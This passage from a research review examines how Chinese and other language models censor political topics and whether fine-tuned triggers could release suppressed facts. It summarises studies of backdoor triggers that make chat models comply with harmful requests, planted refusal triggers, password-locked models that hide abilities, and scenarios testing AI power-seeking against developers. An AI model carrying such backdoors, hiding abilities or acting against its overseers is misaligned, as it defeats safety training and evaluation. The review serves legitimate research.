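in 4,096 unknowns. A solution exists for every possible labelling, as long as no prompt's activity is an exact combination of the others'. Frank's probes also separated prompts about food from prompts about technology perfectly, and they were just as accurate when Frank shuffled the political labels at random. Perfect accuracy on the training prompts is therefore no sign that a model represents political sensitivity.

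A better test is to train the probe on five topics and try it on a sixth. In this test, probes on eight models scored between 93.8% and 100% at their best layer, while probes with shuffled labels scored about 50% in a similar test. The models seem to represent something general about politically sensitive questions. The exact percentages are less reliable, because each test used only two to eight prompts and Frank picked the best layer after seeing the results. For GLM-4-9B, the average score over the middle and later layers was 78.8%, compared with 94.8% at the best layer.

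Detection doesn't determine what a model then writes. People classified 32 Chinese-language replies from each of four models, and the results had little to do with how well the probes worked:

| Model | Probe accuracy on unseen topics | Propaganda | Accurate | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 94% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.8% | 78% | 0% | 41% | 0% |
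| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | 0% | 88% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | 9% | 34% | 59% | 0% |

(A reply could fall into more than one category.)

To test whether the detected signal affects the output, Frank removed the political direction from the internal activity of four models. Frank concludes that three of them, GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini, then answered accurately, but the improvement was small. Of 32 replies from these models, people judged 15 accurate before the intervention and 17 after it. Partly factual replies rose from 5 to 7, and evasions fell from 6 to 4. There was little refusal to remove, since the three models had originally refused only 5, 2 and 3 of 48 prompts.

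Qwen3-8B refused more often, on 23.6% of 72 prompts. Removing a political direction stopped the refusals, but only about one of the 96 resulting replies was accurate. In 39% the model described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and in another 20% it gave the wrong date. Frank's own figure for invention is 72%, which seems to include replies that lost the topic altogether. Frank argues that the direction in this model carries both knowledge of the topic and its sensitivity, so removing it removes both. That is plausible, and it means the test can't show whether Qwen3-8B knows the facts. Casademunt and colleagues give better evidence that Qwen3 models do, since general honesty training brought out some suppressed facts. Training a model to stop refusing when it sees a trigger could likewise make its answers less truthful.

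Frank also cites Yi-1.5-9B, which detects political topics but almost never refuses them, as direct evidence that detection and routing are separate. This evidence is limited because Frank left Yi out of the main results over data quality problems and reports only its refusals, with no score for slant. Frank's results for the Qwen family show that refusal counts can be misleading.

Two other comparisons in the study seem more useful. GLM-Z1-9B answered all 32 English prompts in accurate detail, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, but refused Chinese questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. No one had altered the model, so it had learned many of the facts it didn't give in Chinese. GLM-Z1-9B and GLM-4-9B also come from the same company and, according to Frank, differ in their post-training but not their architecture. On the Chinese prompts, GLM-Z1-9B had a slant score of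 3.75 and GLM-4-9B had 1.08. If they also share their pretraining, later training must account for most of the gap. Frank didn't compare base and chat versions of the same model, so this is the closest the study comes to isolating post-training, though the scores are based on 16 prompts and one AI judge.

Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, looks for the attention heads that turn the detection of a sensitive prompt into a refusal. Attention heads are small units that carry information from one position in the text to another. Frank swapped the activity of single heads between a sensitive prompt and a matched neutral one, and measured how much this closed the gap between the prompts in the probability of an ordinary answer. Of the ten heads tested in Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152, the one that best fit the role of starting the process closed 1.1% of the gap. The corresponding heads closed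 3.4% in Phi-4-mini and 8.5% in Gemma-2-2B. Disabling the Phi-4-mini head left all 30 test refusals in place, while an intervention on 26 heads left 18.

Refusal therefore seems to depend on many parts of the model, starting in the middle layers and growing stronger in later ones. A trigger is unlikely to work by switching a single component on or off, though this doesn't make it harder to train, since fine-tuning adjusts many weights at once. In reasoning models, the refusal process also extends into the chain of thought. In *Steering the CensorShip* (2025), which Frank cites, Cyberey and Evans identified directions in DeepSeek-R1 associated with suppressed reasoning. Frank saw signs of the same thing.

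### State media in the training text

A model that answers openly in English but guardedly in Chinese may have had different post-training for each language, as Frank supposes, but its training text also differs between the two. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) distinguishes biases inherited from training data from restrictions that Chinese regulations require companies to apply. These biases and restrictions can produce much the same answer.

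*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies showing that models can inherit censorship from their training data. The researchers looked for state-coordinated Chinese media in CulturaX, a large open collection of training text, by searching for shared five-word sequences. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was 24%. Commercial models could also complete distinctive phrases from state media 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed general web text, so their training data probably includes state media too.

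The causal evidence comes from an experiment that continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama-2-13B on state-coordinated media and compared its answers with those of the original model. After as few as 6,400 documents, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer to questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions or politics nearly 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The effect spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems. The model became more favourable simply by learning to predict favourable text, without being trained to refuse anything or told the official position.

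Commercial models show the pattern that this would predict. Nine annotators compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which, and rated the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also gave answers more favourable to the government in the local language where the media were less free. Both results are correlations, and post-training could contribute to them. They also measure favourability, and a favourable answer may contain no false statement. Still, a difference between languages does not by itself show that a developer installed censorship after pretraining. Refusals that appear only in Chinese, like GLM-Z1's, are harder to explain by state media, because it consists of assertions rather than refusals.

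### Refusal taught in pretraining

Developers can also put refusal into the pretraining data on purpose. Maini, Goyal and colleagues did this with 1.7-billion-parameter models in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). They rated web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and rewrote the moderately harmful passages to explain the dangers or the history. They turned the worst passages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses, and then into essays on why the request was wrong. They also scattered a special tag through harmful passages so that the model would associate the tag with harmful content.

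Before any post-training, the standard base model produced harmful completions for 44% of the test prompts and the safety-pretrained one for 11%. After post-training that included safety examples, all the models complied with almost no harmful requests, and the difference seemed to have disappeared. It came back when the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with safety. The share of harmful requests that succeeded then depended strongly on the pretraining data:

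| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after fine-tuning on mathematics |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated safe | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral essays | 20.0% |
| The same, with harmfulness tags | about 8% |

Maini and colleagues' main result, a fall from 38.8% to 8.4%, is therefore about how well refusal lasts. Tests run immediately after post-training would have found the models about equally safe. This matters for trigger experiments because two chat models with the same refusal rate may respond very differently to the same fine-tuning.

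The tag is itself a conditioned association, and Maini and colleagues compared teaching it at different stages. After the mathematics training, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded when the tag had been introduced only in post-training, against about 8% when it had been introduced in pretraining. They conclude that associations learned in fine-tuning are brittle. The comparison probably overstates the difference, because the model that learned the tag in pretraining also seems to have been trained on the rewritten text, the refusals and the essays, which had already lowered the rate to 20.0%. Allowing for that, the tag lowered the rate by about 12 percentage points in pretraining and about 9 in post-training, so introducing it in pretraining still worked better, but not by a factor of four.

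In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) removed the refusal directions from the same family of models, then gave each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. Within that family, the model trained on safe and rewritten text alone had refused the largest number of harmful prompts before the removal, but it lost many of those refusals. The model trained on all the types of data lost the fewest. They explain this by suggesting that a mixture of safety data spreads refusal across the model, while training on refusals alone concentrates it in one place. Their results fit the claim about mixed data well. The claim about refusals alone is less certain, since none of the safety-pretrained models they list had refusal dialogues as its only addition. Pretraining also isn't the only thing that matters, because Alibaba's ordinary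 Qwen3 model lost no refusals in the same test.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, varied what the pretraining data said about AI systems. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters and tested them on 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned because it served the AI's own power or survival against its developers' wishes. On scenarios drawn from articles and similar sources, a model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. When invented documents about well-behaved AIs made up about 1% of the data, the rate fell to 9%. Documents about badly behaved AIs instead raised it to 51%. The documents about well-behaved AIs also lowered the rate from 40% to 6% on scenarios for which the researchers had written no documents.

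Identical post-training didn't erase the difference. With a prompt that told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, and the ordinary one 34%. This supports the idea that a base model imitates the kind of assistant described in its training data, which would also explain Pythia's refusals. But Tice and colleagues measured choices between two written options. The safety examples in their post-training also mostly covered other risks, so examples closer to the tested risks might have closed the gap. After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs did better than the ordinary one, which is evidence against the idea.

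Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, with misaligned choices at 15.2% and 13.2% respectively after post-training. Before post-training, late documents had the larger effect. In Waight and colleagues' experiment, Llama-2-13B was trained on the 6,400 state media documents last, and they would probably have changed it less if they had been scattered throughout pretraining. This makes pretraining and fine-tuning somewhat less distinct, since some of the influence attributed to pretraining comes from a small amount of text near the end, which is also what fine-tuning supplies.

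### Knowledge that was never there

Filtering the training data goes further than these methods because it tries to keep the model from learning the facts at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of several 6.9-billion-parameter models. Their stronger filter dropped every document containing two or more blocklisted terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. They then tested the models on questions about biology that is harmless in itself but associated with dangerous expertise. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions without multiple-choice options. Filtering didn't reduce their general abilities.

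The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models, which resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of the strongest of these, circuit breaking, quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on unrelated encyclopedia articles. Fine-tuning on such articles did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, presumably because they did not contain it.

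The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so they lacked the facts but were able to reason with them. The test also covered a whole field of knowledge, whereas a few dozen examples might be enough to teach a single political fact, such as the date of a protest. The resistance that O'Brien and colleagues found is therefore good evidence that a short course of fine-tuning can't restore expertise, but poor evidence that it couldn't teach a handful of censored facts.

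Studies of filtering training data measured different things and got different results. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering reduced what a model knew about dangerous subjects. Tice and colleagues found that removing text about AI reduced how often their model chose misaligned actions, from 45% to 31%. Maini and colleagues found that training only on safe text made a model slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests. A model that has never read anything dangerous may know less about it, but it has also had less opportunity to learn that people decline such requests, so it may agree to help and then give poor help.

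### What each origin means for a trigger

Imitated refusal, slanted text and missing knowledge can all give the user a reply without the fact, but they lower different factors in the formula for openings and continuations.

An imitated refusal fits the earlier worked example, in which the trigger only had to make a factual opening more likely. Training examples don't need to contain the fact being tested, and examples on other subjects might be enough. The Pythia result suggests that a trigger could also work indirectly, by changing which character the model voices. Imitated refusals are the most favourable case for trigger-based fine-tuning. They probably include most refusals of harmful requests by ordinary chat models, except models whose developers built refusal into pretraining in several ways.

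A model trained on slanted text may already open its replies factually 90% of the time. If the official version then follows with a probability of, say, 0.70 and the true statement with a probability of 0.05, the fact appears in 4.5% of replies. A trigger that made the factual opening certain would raise this only to 5%. To reach the 54% of the earlier example, training has to raise the probability of the true statement from 0.05 to 0.60, which means changing the middle of the answer. Waight and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to think this is possible, since 6,400 documents were enough to move a model's answers toward the government's position. The same amount of text may not move them back, because the model may have been trained on far more text from one side than the other, and a change that appears only with a trigger is harder to learn than a general shift.

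If a model lacks the relevant knowledge, a trigger cannot reveal it. Like the model in the earlier example that never learned the fact, it would mostly invent answers and state them confidently, except about facts that the training examples supplied.

An experimenter can partly tell the three apart before any fine-tuning by asking the base model in plain text, asking the chat model in another language, and supplying a factual opening. A true answer under any of these conditions rules out missing knowledge, unless the prompt gave the fact away. Failure under all of them is weaker evidence, because a poor method can stop a model from giving an answer it would otherwise have given, as happened with Qwen3-8B. The experimenter also has to test each fact separately. A model may refuse to discuss one event, repeat the official account of another, and know nothing about a third because hardly anyone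 was free to write about it.

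## Experiments that tie refusal or compliance to a trigger

If post-training produces refusals mainly by changing how replies begin, a trigger should be able to override an ordinary chat model's refusal of harmful requests fairly easily. Researchers have tested this directly by fine-tuning chat models to comply only when a trigger is present. Others have made an arbitrary word control whether a model reasons, or trained a model to show an ability only when given a password. Their experiments don't override a developer's safety training, but they show in more detail how a behaviour comes to depend on a phrase.

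### Compliance on a trigger in GPT-3.5 Turbo

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration on a commercial model in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which let customers upload training examples without seeing the model's weights. They trained the model on 100 harmful requests that ended with the same three made-up words, each paired with a compliant answer, and 100 harmful requests without those words, each paired with a refusal.

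The resulting model was tested on 330 new harmful requests. GPT-4 scored each reply for harm from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5.

| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|
| Original model | 1.8% |
| Trained on 100 harmful examples | 91.8% |
| Trained on 100 harmful examples and 100 safety examples, no trigger | 23.0% |
| Trained with the trigger, tested without it | 4.2% |
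| Trained with the trigger, tested with it | 63.3% |

The most informative comparison is with the 23.0% model, which was trained on the same numbers of harmful and safety examples but without a trigger. Those examples contradicted each other, and the model complied with some requests and refused most. Adding a trigger to the training data removed the contradiction, and the compliance rate was 4.2% on prompts without the trigger and 63.3% on prompts with it. The model had therefore learned to comply when the trigger was present, and had not just lost some of its refusals.

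The trigger still recovered less compliance than ordinary harmful fine-tuning did. Qi and colleagues do not report testing the trained model with a different phrase, so it may have learned to respond to any odd ending. They also do not report testing the original model with the trigger, but this matters little because three made-up words are unlikely to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply on their own. Some of the same researchers later found an even sharper contrast in the Llama-2 experiment described earlier, so the effect was not limited to OpenAI's model.

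### Uneven results in newer models

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained the largest set of such models, about 800, from six chat models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each trigger switched on one of four behaviours: complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, writing in a very negative tone, or disparaging a particular person. For each design, they also trained a control on the same data without the triggered examples.

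For compliance with harmful requests, the strongest trigger in each model gave these results:

| Model | Complied without the trigger | Complied with the trigger | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 38% | 27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13% | 22% | 9 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 1% | 64% | 63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23% | 82% | 59 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 45% | 79% | 34 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 40% | 40 |

Every model complied more often when the trigger was present, but the difference ranged from 9 to 63 points and had no clear relation to model size. These are the best results for each model, so a typical trigger would have a smaller effect. Triggers that worked also worked on three sets of harmful requests not used in training.

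In a LessWrong post about the study, Hughes, Xing and colleagues write that most models showed no leakage when a one-token trigger was absent. That fairly describes Olmo-3-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, but Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B clearly leaked, as the full paper acknowledges. The researchers also tested about 24,000 random tokens, each in place of the trigger. In Llama-3.1-8B, the real trigger ranked first, producing 97% compliance on the requests used for this search, but the median random token still produced 53%. In Qwen3-4B, the real trigger ranked only 345th. Training had made these models' refusals easier to override in general, as well as making the models respond to the trigger.

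The researchers consider this kind of fine-tuning unrealistic because a developer who checked such a model would notice that something was wrong and not release it. This is a reason to doubt that the triggers would stay hidden, but it doesn't undermine the measured increase in compliance.

Hughes and colleagues also tried to confine the change to the trigger by penalizing any departure from the original model when the trigger was absent. This penalty resembles those in the training objective given earlier, but applies to the model's internal activity as well as its output. With the penalty, compliance on the trigger averaged about 9%, compared with about 39% in similar models trained without it. Triggers for a negative tone still worked about 68% of the time. The 68% average excludes Llama-3.1-8B, whose general abilities collapsed under the penalty, but excluding that model from the compliance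 average too would raise the 9% only to about 12%. The researchers suggest that holding the model's ordinary activity fixed conflicts with the internal change needed to switch off refusal. If so, a trigger for compliance may be hard to install without some leakage, at least by this method.

### Refusal on a trigger

Conversely, a trigger can make a model refuse ordinary requests, as *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes. How much this refusal leaks into requests without the trigger depends heavily on the training examples. Models trained on the original data, from a public benchmark called BackdoorLLM, often refused without the trigger as well. The researchers therefore paired each triggered example with the same request without the trigger, followed by an ordinary answer. Since only the trigger distinguished the two requests, the model could not fit the data by refusing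 everything.

They added another set of examples to distinguish the planted refusal from the model's original refusals. These examples paired harmful requests containing the trigger with the original refusals. Without them, the trigger also produced the planted refusal on harmful requests, which the model would have refused anyway. An experiment on political censorship would face the same problem, since a refusal to answer a question about Tiananmen doesn't show which part of the training produced it.

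Planted refusals may also share mechanisms with ordinary ones. According to *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), triggers for refusal are harder to suppress than other triggers, probably because they reuse mechanisms the model needs for safety and for following instructions. Triggers for compliance seem to leave those mechanisms mostly in place. In four of the six models Hughes and colleagues studied, the internal direction associated with refusal was almost as strong after trigger training as in the control. This is consistent with the trigger bypassing refusal instead of erasing it, though the strength of a direction is weak evidence of how the model uses it.

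### Side effects on factual answers

Trigger training can also change how a model answers ordinary factual questions. Hughes and colleagues compared their models with the controls on four standard tests. On the three that cover school science and common sense, the differences were mostly close to zero. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, the differences in accuracy ranged from about −7.5 to +10 points. They conclude that the effects of this kind of fine-tuning are not limited to the trigger.

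TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the standard error of a difference between two models is at most about 2.5 points. Chance alone is unlikely to change one model's score by 10 points, although the ends of a range over many models are always the most extreme results. Hughes and colleagues also found that triggers for compliance lowered accuracy on average, while triggers for a negative tone or for disparaging someone raised it.

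Training a model to be rude on cue may have raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA because the test mostly rewards rejecting popular claims, and a model trained to be negative may reject more claims of every kind, including true ones. The compliance triggers may have lowered accuracy because the training answers came from a collection of harmful replies that had not been selected for truth. The study reports no test of either explanation. Scores on school science hardly changed, so the models probably did not gain or lose much knowledge, and the training more likely changed which of two familiar claims they endorsed.

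This complicates experiments on censorship, because a slanted answer also involves choosing between a true claim and a widely repeated false one. Suppose a team trains a model to answer frankly about one government when it sees a trigger, and finds that the model now gets 10% more of the censored facts right. The tone of the training examples could cause a shift of that size. The controls described earlier, especially the questions about invented events, would help the team rule this out.

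### Giving an arbitrary word an effect

The experiments so far show that a trigger can work, but not which parts of the training data give it its effect. Wang and colleagues studied this by editing the data and retraining the model. They started with the opening that made the base model Olmo-3-7B much better at mathematics, a paragraph break and the word "Okay". In the data for Olmo's mid-training, a late stage of base training, "Okay" begins 83% of the artificial examples of step-by-step reasoning. The word might therefore elicit reasoning only because the two often occur together.

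They trained three copies of the model from the same checkpoint on 10 billion tokens each. One copy saw the original data. For the second, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout. For the third, they made the same replacement and then also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," in a set of short question-and-answer documents. They supplied different openings and measured accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

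| Opening supplied | Original data | "Okay" renamed "chicken" | Renamed, and "okay" attached to questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |

After the renaming, "Chicken" worked about as well as "Okay". Before the renaming, opening with "Chicken" had led the model to make up a problem about chicken nuggets. Accuracy with no opening also rose by 9.5 points, for reasons the researchers don't establish. Subtracting that from the 34.8-point rise after "Chicken" leaves about 25 points that are specific to the word. A trigger's meaning therefore matters much less than what it is paired with in training.

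The results for "Okay" are more relevant to suppressed behaviour. Removing the word from the mid-training data cut its probability after the paragraph break from 0.15 to about 0.0000005, but when the researchers supplied the word, it elicited reasoning as well as before. In the earlier formula, only the probability of the opening fell. Wang and colleagues point out that the opening already had some effect before mid-training, which may be why this effect survived. A model can therefore retain a behaviour that it almost never shows, and a trigger for suppressed facts would have to rely on this.

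The old association disappeared only when the researchers trained a competing one. After training on examples that put "Okay" before questions, the model responded to the word by writing a question, and accuracy fell to 0.2%. In a replication on SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy after this retraining was 2.4% when "Okay" followed a paragraph break but 25.0% when it followed the marker that opens a passage of reasoning. The new examples had never put the word after that marker, so they had not changed its effect there.

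The replication also suggests roughly how many examples a new association needs. SmolLM3's ordinary data mixture contains little step-by-step reasoning, and the renaming changed only about 1,500 places. Accuracy after "Chicken" rose from 1.1% to 11.7%, still well below the 19.0% for "Okay". With more reasoning examples in the mixture and about 27,700 changed places, accuracy was about 26% after either word. In Olmo, the effect also persisted in a run on the full 100 billion tokens, where accuracy after "Chicken" was 76.9%, compared with 18.2% for the model trained on unedited data.

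"Chicken" mostly kept its ordinary meaning in the edited model, which still completed "A chicken is a" with a description of a bird. At the start of a sentence, however, the model often used the word in the new way. Given "Dinner was almost ready. Chicken", it continued with ", I'm going to go get my coat".

In all these tests the word came at the start of the model's reply, whereas a trigger usually appears in the user's message. In an experiment closer to that case, the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data and then put "Think duck duck goose" in the prompt. Accuracy rose from 6.4% to 16.5%. With "Think step by step" it rose from 12.2% to 14.9%, even though that phrase was no longer in the data, so the gain specific to the new phrase is about 7 points, much less than for "Chicken". An arbitrary phrase in the prompt can acquire the effect of an instruction,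 but the evidence is weaker than for words at the start of the reply, and the original instruction had only a modest effect to begin with.

### Openings that lead to refusal or compliance

Wang and colleagues then tested safety, again in the base version of Olmo-3-7B, with 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that sound unsafe, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). An automated classifier judged whether each reply was a refusal and, separately, whether it was harmful.

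| Opening supplied | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Harmful replies to unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
| An apology | 99.4% | 89.1% | 0.1% |
| The reasoning opening | 81.9% | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| A word of eager agreement | 17.7% | 3.6% | 56.5% |

The apology produced refusals almost regardless of the request. The reasoning opening was much more selective, probably because the model considered the request before answering. A trigger that changes the opening can therefore affect both how often the model refuses and how well it separates dangerous requests from harmless ones.

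The evidence for a link to training data is weaker here than for mathematics. After an apology, the model's internal activity resembled its activity on documents that contain refusals, which suggests that it learned the pattern from them. But the researchers did not edit those documents and retrain the model, as they had done with "okay", so this is only a correlation. The selective effect also seems specific to Olmo. In two Qwen3 base models, the same opening made the models refuse unsafe requests less often. Anyone designing a trigger to work through an opening has to find one that suits the particular model, and for mathematics the researchers found none that worked in Llama-3.1-8B.

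### Abilities behind a password

A password-locked model has an ability that it shows only when the prompt contains a password. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models to study whether evaluators could miss a dangerous ability. They fine-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters to imitate a strong model when the password was present and a much weaker one otherwise. The tasks included programming, mathematics, finding errors in code and multiple-choice questions. They then tried to bring out the hidden ability without the password.

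On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. When the demonstrations came from a mediocre model, performance stayed below the hidden level no matter how many the researchers used.

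In a model locked on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations of one also restored the other, even when each had its own password. One good answer can't teach a model to program, so the model must have kept the ability, and locking had changed only when the model showed it. This is a drawback for triggers, because if a few good examples can unlock a model without the password, the password won't remain the only way to unlock it for long.

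When the researchers had no demonstrations, they used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming, but it did poorly in mathematics when the locked model imitated one so weak that it almost never gave a correct answer to reward. Reinforcement learning would have the same problem with a model that almost never states a censored fact. Training a trigger on written examples avoids this problem because the examples supply the answers.

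To test whether fine-tuning had made the locks unusually easy to remove, the researchers trained tiny models on an artificial task. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning, though all of them eventually unlocked. Suppression seems harder to undo when it is introduced earlier, as with refusals that developers build into pretraining.

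### Whose suppression the trigger overrode

The password experiments come closest to releasing something that a model holds back, but they are weak evidence that a trigger could release what a developer has suppressed. The same training taught the model to hide an ability and to show it when given the password, so the model learned the password as an exception from the start, which a censored model has not done. Greenblatt and colleagues add that they had specially trained the hidden ability, which may make it easier to bring out than one hidden for other reasons. The "chicken" experiments gave a new cue to a behaviour that the model already showed, so they did not involve releasing anything suppressed.

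The studies of GPT-3.5 Turbo and of the six newer chat models tested refusals that the models' developers, not the experimenters, had trained into them. They show that a trigger can override such refusals, often for more than half of the requests, but not that it always can. Even the best trigger left Qwen3-4B refusing most requests, and neither study included the safety-pretrained models of Maini and colleagues, which had kept more of their refusals under ordinary fine-tuning.

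These two studies also don't show that triggered answers are correct. Their judges checked whether a reply complied with the harmful request, and a confident reply with wrong instructions can pass that test. This standard is reasonable for evaluating safety, but not for evaluating answers about political facts.

There is also less reason to expect a trigger trained on one political fact to work on another. Refusals of very different requests begin similarly, so 100 examples of compliance can change how a model responds to hundreds of requests it never saw in training. Slanted answers have no common opening to change. An answer about Tiananmen may leave out the deaths, while one about Xinjiang may describe detention camps as vocational schools, and training a model to correct the first gives it no information about the second. To correct both, the model would have to learn something more general,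 such as to prefer independent reports over government statements.

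## Experiments that change what a model says about facts

Honesty learned on one censored subject might carry over to another. Casademunt and colleagues trained models to admit when their answers were dishonest, then asked them about censored subjects that the training had not mentioned. Their experiment is the best evidence that fine-tuning can make a model state facts it had already learned, rather than teaching it new ones.

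### Releasing what a model already knows

The test questions cover 12 subjects, including Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Hong Kong and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. An OpenAI model wrote 960 candidate questions, and Qwen3-32B answered each one five times. Casademunt and colleagues kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test. They scored a refusal halfway between a false answer and a true one, so the selection favoured questions that draw false statements. They chose this deliberately because they expected that just removing refusals would do very well on questions the model always refuses.

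They collected ten answers to each question from Qwen3-32B and from a smaller model in the same family, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. A reference fact counts as recovered if the ten answers state it correctly more often than they contradict it.

The honesty training used conversations about other topics. In each one, the assistant gives a reply that may be honest or deceptive, the user asks whether it was fully honest and unbiased, and the assistant answers truthfully. The models were trained only on this last answer.

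| | Qwen3-32B, before | Qwen3-32B, after | Qwen3-VL-8B, before | Qwen3-VL-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts recovered over ten answers | 68.8% | 77.3% | 26.5% | 73.2% |
| Facts contradicted more often than stated | 22.2% | 16.6% | 43.8% | 20.2% |
| Facts stated in a single answer | 44.9% | 55.4% | 14.1% | 52.3% |
| Answers that contradict at least one fact | 36.6% | 32.9% | 45.4% | 37.0% |
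| Refusals | 6.4% | 4.1% | 17.6% | 0.9% |

The smaller model can't have learned the extra facts from the training conversations, which did not contain them. An uncensored model didn't supply them indirectly either, because Qwen3-32B generated the conversations. Guessing is unlikely to explain the 47-point rise, because the reference facts include details such as the year Falun Gong's founder left China. Longer answers might mention more facts by chance, but they would not halve the share of facts the model contradicts. The model must have learned most of these facts before the honesty training.

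Fewer refusals also explain only a small part of the increase. If the smaller model had only stopped refusing, and its new answers had been as good as its old ones, the share of facts in a single answer would have risen from 14% to about 17%. It rose to 52%, so most of the gain came from questions the model had already been answering evasively or falsely. This is encouraging for trigger-based fine-tuning because it shows that fine-tuning can change the body of a slanted answer without examples on the same subject.

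Qwen3-32B gained only 8.5 points, less than twice the standard error of the gain if the two figures are independent. This larger model had recovered more than two-thirds of the facts before training, so it had less room to improve.

Two other results support the view that these models keep the facts. Casademunt and colleagues asked each model whether its own answers were accurate, presenting them as another model's. Qwen3-32B classified 86% correctly (averaged over true and false answers) and the smaller model 83%, compared with 92% and 96% for an uncensored model given the same answers. They also tried two prompting methods, without any training, on much larger models. These raised the share of facts recovered from 26% to 87% and 92% in DeepSeek-R1, and from 40% to 81% and 67% in Qwen3.5-397B.

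No method removed all the falsehoods. With the best one, 17% of Qwen3-32B's answers still contradicted a reference fact, compared with 4% for the uncensored model that had supplied the facts. Removing the smaller model's refusal direction cut refusals to 0.6% but raised the share of answers with a falsehood from 45% to 58%. The same intervention reduced falsehoods in Qwen3-32B, so the effect depends on what a model says when it doesn't refuse.

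### Why the source of the training answers matters

The everyday instructions that also reduced Qwen3's censorship came from Alpaca, a standard dataset with answers from an OpenAI model. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that any further training may partly undo censorship, or that examples of following instructions may encourage honesty.

To check, they kept the questions but replaced the answers with new ones from DeepSeek-V3.2, itself a Chinese model, and the benefit disappeared. The paper's main text reports that honesty scores fell, while its appendix says they were close to the original model's. Both statements rest on only the ten tuning questions, so the difference between "worse" and "unchanged" hardly matters. Either result counts against the idea that further training is enough by itself, because the two training sets differed only in their answers.

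Casademunt and colleagues think the original Alpaca answers may have moved the models toward non-Chinese values. DeepSeek's answers may also have been guarded in ways that preserved the Qwen models' habits, though nobody has tested this. But answers from Western models are not always more effective. Honesty examples with answers from Qwen models generally worked better than those with answers from Anthropic's Claude, perhaps because they were closer to what the models being trained would normally write.

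In a trigger experiment, the same author should therefore write both the triggered and untriggered examples. If an American model wrote the triggered answers and a Chinese model wrote the others, the trigger might switch on a whole way of answering, which the experimenter could mistake for the release of particular facts.

### Three ways to teach a fact

Researchers studying this have mostly taught models false facts, because a model that states one can't have learned it in pretraining. They have used three main methods.

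The first is to edit the weights directly. ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats a weight matrix W in one of the model's middle layers as a lookup table. Suppose the aim is to make the model complete "The capital of France is" with "Rome". The model's activity at the end of the subject, "France", gives a list of numbers k, the key, and the matrix turns it into another list, Wk, the stored value. ROME searches for a new value v that makes the model answer "Rome", and then replaces W with

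W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ

where u is a list of numbers chosen so that uᵀk = 1. Multiplying W′ by k then gives exactly v. Many choices of u satisfy this condition, and ROME picks the one that least disturbs what the matrix does with other keys. MEMIT, from the same group, spreads the changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

Editing works best for facts that link one subject to one object. A slanted account of June 1989 has no single wrong word to replace, so an editor would have to break the true account into many small associations and hope that the model combines them.

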